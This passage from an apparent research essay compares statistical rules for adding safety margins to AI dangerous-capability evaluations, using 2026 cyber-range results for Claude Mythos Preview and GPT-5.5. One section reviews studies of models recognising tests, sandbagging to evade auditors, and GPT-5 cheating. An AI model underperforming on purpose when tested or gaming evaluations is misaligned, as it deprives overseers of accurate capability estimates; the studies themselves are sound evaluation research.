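Newer models also tended to reach higher scores at large budgets, so δ may grow with capability, but the formula for the allowance treats the two as independent. If both are normal, a positive correlation raises the estimate by their covariance multiplied by *a*. With standard deviations of 5 points each, a correlation of 0.5 and *a* = 0.2, the increase is 2.5 points.

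Larger token budgets limit evaluators to fewer attempts, which makes their estimates less certain. In its tests on the simulated network, AISI ran some models 15 times with up to 10 million tokens but only five times with up to 100 million. If the attempts are independent, going from 15 to five triples the variance due to chance and the part of the LINEX margin that depends on it. A developer who cared only about keeping the margin small would choose the 15 shorter runs, although the five longer ones are better evidence of what an attacker could do.

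The model may also change. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version did so in 6 of 10. AISI reports that the later version also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at a second simulated network that no model had completed before. With only ten attempts each, luck could explain the difference on the first network. But evaluators who tested only the early version would have had no data on the later one, and a margin based on σ would not have covered the change.

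### Models that recognise tests or hold back

These gaps all arise because evaluators give a model too little to work with. A gap could also arise because the model performs below its ability. To do so only during tests, it would have to tell tests from real use, and there is good evidence that many models can to some extent.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models whose internal workings are open to researchers. Simple classifiers were trained on the models' internal activity to distinguish test prompts from prompts typical of real use. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifiers identified the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models therefore represent something related to the difference, though that does not prove that they act on it.

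What a model says about being tested can be misleading. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite AISI's results for two Claude models:

| Model | Identified a test when asked afterwards | Mentioned being tested unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.5% | 2.3% |

An evaluator who saw only the last column might conclude that the newer model recognised tests less often. The middle column does not prove that the model recognised the test while working on it, because being asked may itself prompt a model to consider whether it was being tested. Donnelly and colleagues examined whether interpretability methods could detect such recognition. They trained a model to signal when it recognised a test, then tried ten classifiers and two other kinds of interpretability method without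 showing them the signal. None of the methods was consistently better than chance.

A model can recognise a test without underperforming on it. Most of the research that Donnelly and colleagues review is about whether models behave more safely when they think someone is testing them, and the measured effects range from very small to substantial. A model that refuses more harmful requests during a test could look less capable than it is, but how much those refusals would lower its capability score is a separate question.

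Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied whether testers would notice deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. One team prepared five models. It trained two to do worse on certain tests, by at least ten percentage points on one of them. The other three were harmless but had odd habits that might arouse suspicion. A second team, which did not know which models were which, had 160 person-hours to examine transcripts, vary the prompts and study the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five correctly, flagging all three harmless models and missing one of the two sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

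The researchers created the sandbagging on purpose, so these counts don't measure how common it is, and five models are too few to estimate a detection rate. Still, the counts suggest that evaluators should not assume δ is zero just because nobody noticed anything suspicious.

More encouragingly, training a model on a single correct example of the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. The same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, which made it unreliable for identifying the sandbagging ones. This is much less of a problem for estimating capability. If a malicious user could train the model in the same way, the higher score is the relevant one, whatever the reason for the lower score. Taylor and colleagues caution that models trained to underperform may be easier to restore than models that underperform without having been trained to.

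Evaluators can also gather evidence that a particular model is not holding back. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how an AI system reviewed the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 and helped METR conclude that strategic underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI's answers to a checklist added some confidence. The review also found many cases of the model cheating, which can make a score too high. Such a review is less informative about models that recognise tests without mentioning it in their reasoning.

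"Unlikely" is hard to put into the LINEX formula, because the formula is very sensitive to small probabilities of a large gap. When a is 0.2, a 1% chance that the model is hiding 30 points of capability adds 8.1 points to the first evaluation's estimate, raising it from 52.5 to 60.6. A 0.1% chance adds only 1.7 points, raising it to 54.2. The developer would need safeguards at 1% but not at 0.1%, and no existing test can distinguish between those probabilities.

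### What the rule rewards

More precise testing reduces the margin, but so does understating σ. If σ is really 10 and the developer reports 7, a 30% understatement, the margin falls by about half, from 10 points to 4.9.

A developer could understate uncertainty without inventing data. It could count repeated runs as independent, leave out the uncertainty about how hard the tasks are, or choose a prior with thin tails, and each choice might sound reasonable by itself. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies often rely on internal tests that third parties cannot easily verify, and that when one company adopts weaker or less verifiable conditions for safeguards, its competitors come under pressure to do the same. Their argument is about thresholds, but it applies equally to error bars.

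An auditor could check σ by repeating evaluations with new tasks. If a developer reports a σ of 5 and the repeat is equally precise, the two results should typically differ by about 7 points (5√2). Suppose the auditor repeats ten evaluations and wants no more than a 5% chance of accusing an honest developer. If the true σ is twice the reported one, the auditor will notice 92% of the time. If the developer has understated σ by 30%, the auditor will notice only about 53% of the time, although the margin is half what it should be. Ten repeats are also a lot to ask, since each may take weeks.

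Such an audit would miss an elicitation gap if both evaluations used the same budget and tools, because their results would agree and both be too low. The rule also gives the developer no reason to look for the gap. Better elicitation costs money and usually raises the estimate, whereas more runs of a weakly elicited test reduce the margin.

A regulator could change this by adding a default allowance for δ, such as the 9.6 points in the earlier example, to every evaluation. The developer could replace the default with a smaller figure only by showing, for instance, that scores had stopped rising well before the largest budget, or that training the model on examples of the task made no difference. Thorough elicitation would then sometimes lower the estimate, so a developer confident in its model would have a reason to do it. The default would still be a judgment, and there is little evidence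 that 9.6 points is enough for hacking tasks on which every model is still improving at 50 million tokens.

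## Other cautious rules and current practice, compared on the same results

LINEX is sensitive to misjudged inputs, but a developer who rejects it still needs a way to act on an uncertain result. Statistics and risk analysis offer four alternatives, each requiring the user to specify something different.

| Rule | When it calls for safeguards | What the user must specify |
|---|---|---|
| LINEX | The LINEX estimate d* reaches T | The asymmetry parameter a, on a stated scale |
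| Quantile rule | A fixed upper percentile of the posterior reaches T | How many times worse an underestimate is than an equal overestimate |
| One-sided test | The data cannot rule out a success rate at or above a limit | The limit, and how often the test may wrongly clear a model |
| Signal detection | The score passes a cut-off that depends on the cost of each error | Both costs, the share of models that are dangerous, and how dangerous and harmless models score |
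| Direct comparison | Expected harm reaches the cost of safeguards | The harm at every level of capability, and the cost of safeguards |

### The quantile rule

Suppose each point of underestimation costs c_u and each point of overestimation costs c_o. Raising the declared capability d slightly saves c_u if θ is above d and costs c_o if θ is below it. The two effects balance when

P(θ ≤ d) = c_u/(c_u + c_o).

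The best estimate is therefore a fixed percentile of the posterior. A developer who declares the 95th percentile treats a point of underestimation as 19 times as bad as a point of overestimation, whether or not anyone intended that ratio.

In a normal posterior, the 95th percentile is 1.645σ above the mean. The table compares this percentile with the LINEX estimate for a mean of 50 and a = 0.2.

| Standard deviation σ | LINEX estimate | 95th percentile |
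|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52.5 | 58.2 |
| 10 | 60 | 66.4 |
| 16.45 | 77.1 | 77.1 |
| 20 | 90 | 82.9 |

With a threshold of 60, both rules lead to extra safeguards after the second evaluation in the running example, but not after the first. The quantile rule adds more points in both cases. But its margin is proportional to σ and the LINEX margin to σ², so the LINEX margin is larger when σ is high enough. The two are equal when aσ²/2 = 1.645σ, which gives σ = 3.29/a, or 16.45 with a = 0.2.

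The decisions can differ in either direction. If a precise test gives a mean of 57 and a standard deviation of 3, the 95th percentile is 61.9 and the LINEX estimate is 57.9. The model has a 16% chance of being over the threshold, but if it is over, it is probably not by much. If harm grows exponentially with a = 0.2, expected harm is only 0.66K, where K is the cost of the safeguards, so the quantile rule is too cautious.

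Suppose a crude test gives a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 20. The 95th percentile is 57.9 and the LINEX estimate is 65. Expected harm is 2.7K, although the chance of exceeding the threshold is only 4%. But half of that harm comes from capabilities above 105. If harm stops growing at a capability of 80, expected harm falls to 0.45K, and the quantile rule is right not to require safeguards.

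The same problem appears at the standard deviation where LINEX becomes more cautious than the quantile rule. At that point, half of the exponential average comes from capabilities more than 54 points above the mean, which together have a probability of about 1 in 2,000. With a normal posterior, LINEX is therefore more cautious only when it relies heavily on capabilities that the evaluators know very little about.

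The quantile rule has the opposite weakness, because it does not account for how far the posterior extends beyond the chosen percentile. In the earlier case, a 1% chance that a model is hiding 30 points of capability raises the first evaluation's LINEX estimate from 52.5 to 60.6, but its 95th percentile only from 58.2 to 58.7. If the model might be hiding 60 points instead of 30, the percentile would still be 58.7.

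The quantile rule is more robust than LINEX in other respects. It gives a finite answer for every posterior, including the t distribution that made the LINEX estimate infinite. In that example, which had five measurements, the 95th percentile is 60.7. Reporting a σ of 7 instead of 10 lowers the quantile margin by 30%, from 16.4 to 11.5 points, but halves the LINEX margin. The percentile also doesn't depend on the scale. In the time-horizon example, the 90th percentile is 25 hours whether the evaluators work in hours or in logarithms of hours.

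### Testing whether a capability is absent

Developers often want to claim that a model cannot do something. No finite number of failures proves this, but a one-sided test can support the weaker claim that the model's success rate p is below some limit p₀. Evaluators start by assuming that p is at least p₀, and reject this assumption only if a model with a success rate of exactly p₀ would do this badly or worse at most 5% of the time.

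If a model fails all n trials, that probability is (1 − p₀)ⁿ. Setting it equal to 5% and solving for p₀ gives an upper bound on the success rate:

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After ten straight failures the bound is about 0.26, so they cannot rule out a model that succeeds a quarter of the time. Ruling out a 10% rate takes 29 straight failures, and ruling out a 1% rate takes 299.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) derives exact tests of this kind for any number of successes. It also calculates the tests' power, the probability of reaching the reassuring conclusion when it is true. The paper applies its methods to published data and finds that several widely cited evaluations reporting no dangerous capability had too little power to support the accompanying policy claims.

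Small evaluations can have no power. With ten trials and a limit of 10%, even a model that never succeeds cannot pass, because a model with a 10% success rate would fail all ten trials 35% of the time. With 29 trials, a model whose true success rate is 1% passes 75% of the time. With 46 trials, a model can succeed once and still pass, which raises the 1% model's chance of passing to 92%.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential test, in which evaluators check the evidence as it accumulates and stop once it is strong enough. When the capability is absent, the sequential test takes up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed-length test with the same guarantees.

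With the limit of 10% and the true rate of 1%, a failure is 1.1 times as probable at the true rate as at the limit, and a success is a tenth as probable. The evaluators multiply these ratios as the results come in, and conclude that the rate is below the limit once the product reaches 18, the value for a 5% error rate and 90% power. This takes 31 straight failures, 15 fewer than the fixed test's 46 trials, but each success means that about 24 more failures are needed.

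A developer that tests many capabilities has more chances to clear a dangerous one by mistake. If a model exactly meets the limit on ten independent capabilities, ten tests with a 5% error rate will wrongly clear at least one of them up to 40% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer two corrections. The simpler one, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For ten tests and a limit of 10%, it raises the required number of straight failures from 29 to 51. The Simes correction is less strict because it considers all the results together.

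Clean records provide even less information about rare events. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares two possible rates of harmful output, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. If both were equally likely at first, 520 trials without a harmful output would lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%. One harmful output in the 520 trials would instead raise it to about 61%.

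One-sided tests can also reverse the burden of proof. Anterola and colleagues propose that a developer should add stronger safeguards when a model's rate of completing a simulated network attack is distinguishable from zero. They use an exact lower confidence bound so that the decision does not depend on "a single noisy draw". But this bound is above zero whenever the model succeeds at least once, so a single success is enough to require the safeguards. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail every trial in 35% of ten-trial evaluations, and so would not trigger them. A developer could make this outcome more likely by running fewer trials, which is why Anterola and colleagues want the number fixed in advance.

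Neither form of the test accounts for how much harm a mistake would cause. An error rate of 5% might be reasonable for a model that helps with petty fraud but far too high for one that helps start a pandemic. A developer using LINEX at least has to state how fast harm grows, although the resulting margin doesn't guarantee any limit on how often the developer will wrongly clear a model.

### Rules that use the costs of both errors

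Signal detection theory grew out of problems such as deciding whether a blip on a radar screen was an aircraft. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, applies it to AI regulation. The regulator observes a score and must decide whether it comes from a harmless innovation or a dangerous one. Intervention is worthwhile when the score is sufficiently more probable for a dangerous innovation than for a harmless one. The ratio of the two probabilities must be at least

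(P₀/P₁) × (cost of a false alarm/cost of a missed danger),

where P₀ and P₁ are the shares of innovations that are harmless and dangerous.

Suppose harmless models have a true capability of 50, dangerous ones have 70, and a missed danger costs 19 times as much as a false alarm. If scores are normally distributed around these values with a standard deviation of σ, the cut-off is

60 − (σ²/20) × log(19P₁/P₀).

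| Share of models that are dangerous | Cut-off if σ = 5 | Cut-off if σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 56.3 | 45.3 |
| 1 in 10 | 59.1 | 56.3 |
| 1 in 20 | 60 | 60 |

The adjustment grows with the variance, as it does under LINEX. But if fewer than 1 in 20 models are dangerous, a noisier test raises the cut-off, because a high score is then more likely to be a false alarm. LINEX also uses this base rate, but through the posterior, so evaluators should treat a surprisingly high score with some suspicion if dangerous models are rare. A developer that adds a LINEX margin to the raw score leaves out this correction.

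Besides intervening or allowing the innovation, Kaivanto considers waiting and monitoring. When one error has a far higher expected loss than the other, the regulator should act at once. When the expected losses are closer, more information is worth waiting for. A limited, supervised trial can keep potential losses small enough to justify waiting. Similarly, a developer could run better tests while giving only a few trusted customers access to a model.

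Kaivanto doubts that such trials suit general-purpose models, because nobody can credibly estimate the loss from misclassifying a model with so many uses. This is a serious objection to any rule based on losses, though it is somewhat weaker when the rule is applied to a single use, such as a particular kind of cyberattack, rather than to the whole model.

This form of signal detection also has only two categories, so a model barely over the threshold counts the same as one far beyond it. Direct comparison avoids this problem, but the developer must know the whole harm curve to use it.

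Few developers know that much, but they can still make some decisions by direct comparison. In Anterola and colleagues' cyber model, the additional harm from public access to Claude Mythos Preview exceeds $1 billion a year for every level of current cybercrime losses they consider, from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Whether the additional harm from access for vetted customers also exceeds $1 billion a year depends on assumptions about how well the vetting works, which Anterola and colleagues chose themselves for illustration.

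### The cyber-range results of April 2026

Test results for two models from April 2026 show how the rules work on real data. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later that month. AISI tested both on its simulated 32-step network attack, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

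The published counts differ. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the report accompanying the model, gives AISI's result as 1 in 10. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave 3 in 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 in 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. Anterola and colleagues list 2 in 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 in 10 for Mythos Preview, although the system card is among their sources. The April figures are therefore 1 in 10 for GPT-5.5 and 3 in 10 for Mythos Preview, not the 2 and 6 they list.

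The rules give different estimates for each count. In the table, the posterior mean, LINEX and the quantile rule use a uniform prior, and LINEX uses a = 10, as in the earlier example of ten failures. The last column gives the exact one-sided bound, which uses no prior.

| Completions in 10 attempts | Posterior mean | LINEX estimate | 95th percentile | Exact 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
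| 0 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Suppose a developer restricts access to any model whose estimated success rate reaches 50%. With one completion, GPT-5.5 would stay below the limit under every rule. With two, the exact bound would put it just over the limit. With three, the 95th percentile would also put it over, but the LINEX estimate would still be below 50%. Only the newer version of Mythos Preview reaches the limit under every rule. The decision for GPT-5.5 therefore depends on both the rule and the report the developer uses.

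Ten attempts are also too few to rank the models with confidence. If both had the same true success rate and completed the attack four times between them, Mythos Preview would account for at least three of the four successes about 29% of the time. For a result of 6 against 3, the corresponding chance is 18%. On AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time and GPT-5.5 67% (±16 percentage points).

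The LINEX column also assumes that harm multiplies by e with each ten-percentage-point rise in the success rate. Expected harm after six completions is then about 213 times the expected harm after none. If harm is instead proportional to the success rate, as in the expected-harm model, the ratio is 7. In that case the developer needs no LINEX margin, though it might still raise the posterior mean to allow for an elicitation gap.

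### How the companies responded

OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" but not "Critical", the two cyber levels in its policy, and released it to the public with stronger cyber safeguards than its earlier models had. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets.

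AISI's network contains no hardened targets, so a completed attack there could not show that a model was Critical. OpenAI relied mainly on other tests. It gave GPT-5.5 a large amount of computing power and had it work on widely used, well-defended software, including browsers. Over several days the model found credible flaws and gained partial control in some cases, but did not produce a complete working attack. OpenAI says the main limit was the model's judgment in developing attacks, including which leads to pursue.

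Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, mainly to help them secure their own systems. It explains that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and that attackers could use the same abilities. It also says that its scaling policy did not require the restriction. Anterola and colleagues note that an earlier version of the policy had described a possible cyber threshold without deciding where to set it, and that the February 2026 version dropped it, leaving the policy with no cyber threshold.

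The companies therefore treated models with similar test results differently, and no threshold on the network test explains the difference. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), sceptics of Anthropic's claims pointed out that GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. OpenAI judged that its safeguards made public access acceptable, while Anthropic began with limited access. They differed at least partly over what safeguards can achieve, which a margin on the capability estimate does not measure.

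In a third comparison, neither GPT-5.3-Codex nor GPT-5.4 completed the attack, yet OpenAI had already classified both as High. After ten failures, the exact upper bound on a model's success rate is still 26%, which supports that caution.

Both companies later widened access. In May, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*). Anthropic developed its Claude Fable models to release Mythos-level capabilities more broadly, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI again rated its GPT-5.6 models below "Critical" because, according to their system card, they could not carry out complete autonomous attacks on hardened targets in testing.

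### How developers add caution now

Developers already lean towards caution in several ways, but rarely with a calculated margin. The simplest way is to apply safeguards when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic did this in 2025 with Claude Opus 4, and has since described a "zone of ambiguity" in which tests cannot show whether a model is over a threshold. It did the same with Mythos Preview, applying strong filters and access controls because it found it hard to be confident whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological and chemical weapons.

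The exact position of a threshold matters less under Anthropic's current policy. Earlier versions required the company to decide whether each model needed a particular set of safeguards. The company must still say whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it now gives more weight to an overall assessment of risk, and it may examine the threshold in less detail if its safeguards already keep the risk low. A LINEX margin would then change nothing, because the safeguards are already in place.

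Another cautious rule is to test several versions of a model and report the highest score on each test. Anthropic does this for its automated biology and chemistry tests, and includes a version without the usual safeguards against harmful requests. This guards against choosing a weak version by accident, but it also adds a hidden margin that depends on how many versions the company tests. If the versions are equally capable and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score will be too high by an average of 4.2 points with three versions and 5.8 points with five. If all the versions take the same tasks, their errors will partly coincide and the margin will be smaller.

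OpenAI does something similar in its cyber tests. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, so a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts still passes more than half the time. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 scenarios. This rule is more cautious than reporting an average, but a failed scenario is still weak evidence of inability, because 16 straight failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 17%. GPT-5.4 failed one scenario that both its predecessor and its successor passed, which may just be bad luck.

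For one set of biology questions, OpenAI also reports what a model's score would be if every refusal counted as a success. This limits the effect of refusals, but the test can still miss a capability in other ways, and OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on capability. Some of its thresholds have no visible allowance for error. For example, it decided in advance that a 30% jump on a set of biochemistry tests would call for further investigation, and it proposes 50% accuracy at identifying certain protein binders as the level for concern.

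Google DeepMind's alert thresholds come closest to the kind of margin LINEX would produce, because they are deliberately set below the critical capability levels. But Google has published no formula that ties the distance to the precision of its tests. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies are also hard to compare because Google's cyber threshold depends on additional expected harm, while OpenAI's depends on what a model can do. The same model could therefore meet OpenAI's High threshold but not Google's.

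The EU code of practice lets developers choose how to calculate the safety margin. They could use LINEX, a percentile or a reasoned judgment.

The independent review *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* calls for thresholds with safety margins because dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly. But a margin has to be measured from a clearly defined point, and all twelve companies in the assessment scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. According to AISI, confidence that a model lacks a capability should also fall as its test results approach a threshold. LINEX would quantify that advice, but only if the threshold has already been placed on a scale.

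### What a LINEX margin would make explicit

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that thresholds should be quantitative while accounting for uncertainty, so that people can see when a model is approaching one. The paper proposes Bayesian networks, which connect the factors behind a risk and update their probabilities as evidence arrives. Such a network could supply the posterior that a LINEX estimate requires.

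Most of the company thresholds they collect contain no numbers. An exception is the AI company Magic, whose policy covers models that would cut an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown flaws, or of breaking critical infrastructure, by at least a factor of ten. Suppose evaluators estimate a fivefold reduction, with a normal posterior on the logarithmic scale and a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of two. The 95th percentile is a 15.6-fold reduction, so the quantile rule puts the model over the threshold. With an a of 2, meaning harm quadruples whenever the reduction doubles, the LINEX estimate is an 8.1-fold reduction, which is below the threshold. The estimate would cross the threshold if a were 2.9 or more.

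If a developer published these figures, outsiders could see what its caution depends on. They could dispute the claim that harm only quadruples, or argue that the evaluators' uncertainty was greater than a factor of two. At present, outsiders who disagree with a company's decision often cannot tell whether the company expects less harm than they do, trusts its tests more, or accepts more risk.

Other judgments would remain, including whether the safeguards work and whether the right quantity was measured. For example, Anthropic's threshold for automated research concerns AI that compresses two years of progress into one. When the company examined its models' capabilities over time, it found that progress had sped up by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on when it assumed the change began. Almost any cautious rule applied to that range would give an estimate above two.

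Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. It attributed the gains it could identify to human research, and the measurement covered the period before Mythos Preview could have contributed much. In a survey, technical staff estimated that they were roughly four times as productive with the model as they would be without AI, but Anthropic estimated that this would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two. It was less confident that the model was below the threshold than it had been for any earlier model. If Anthropic is right about the cause, the measured acceleration is not an estimate of the relevant capability, so adding a margin to it would be pointless. Otherwise, most of the measured range is already over the threshold without a margin.
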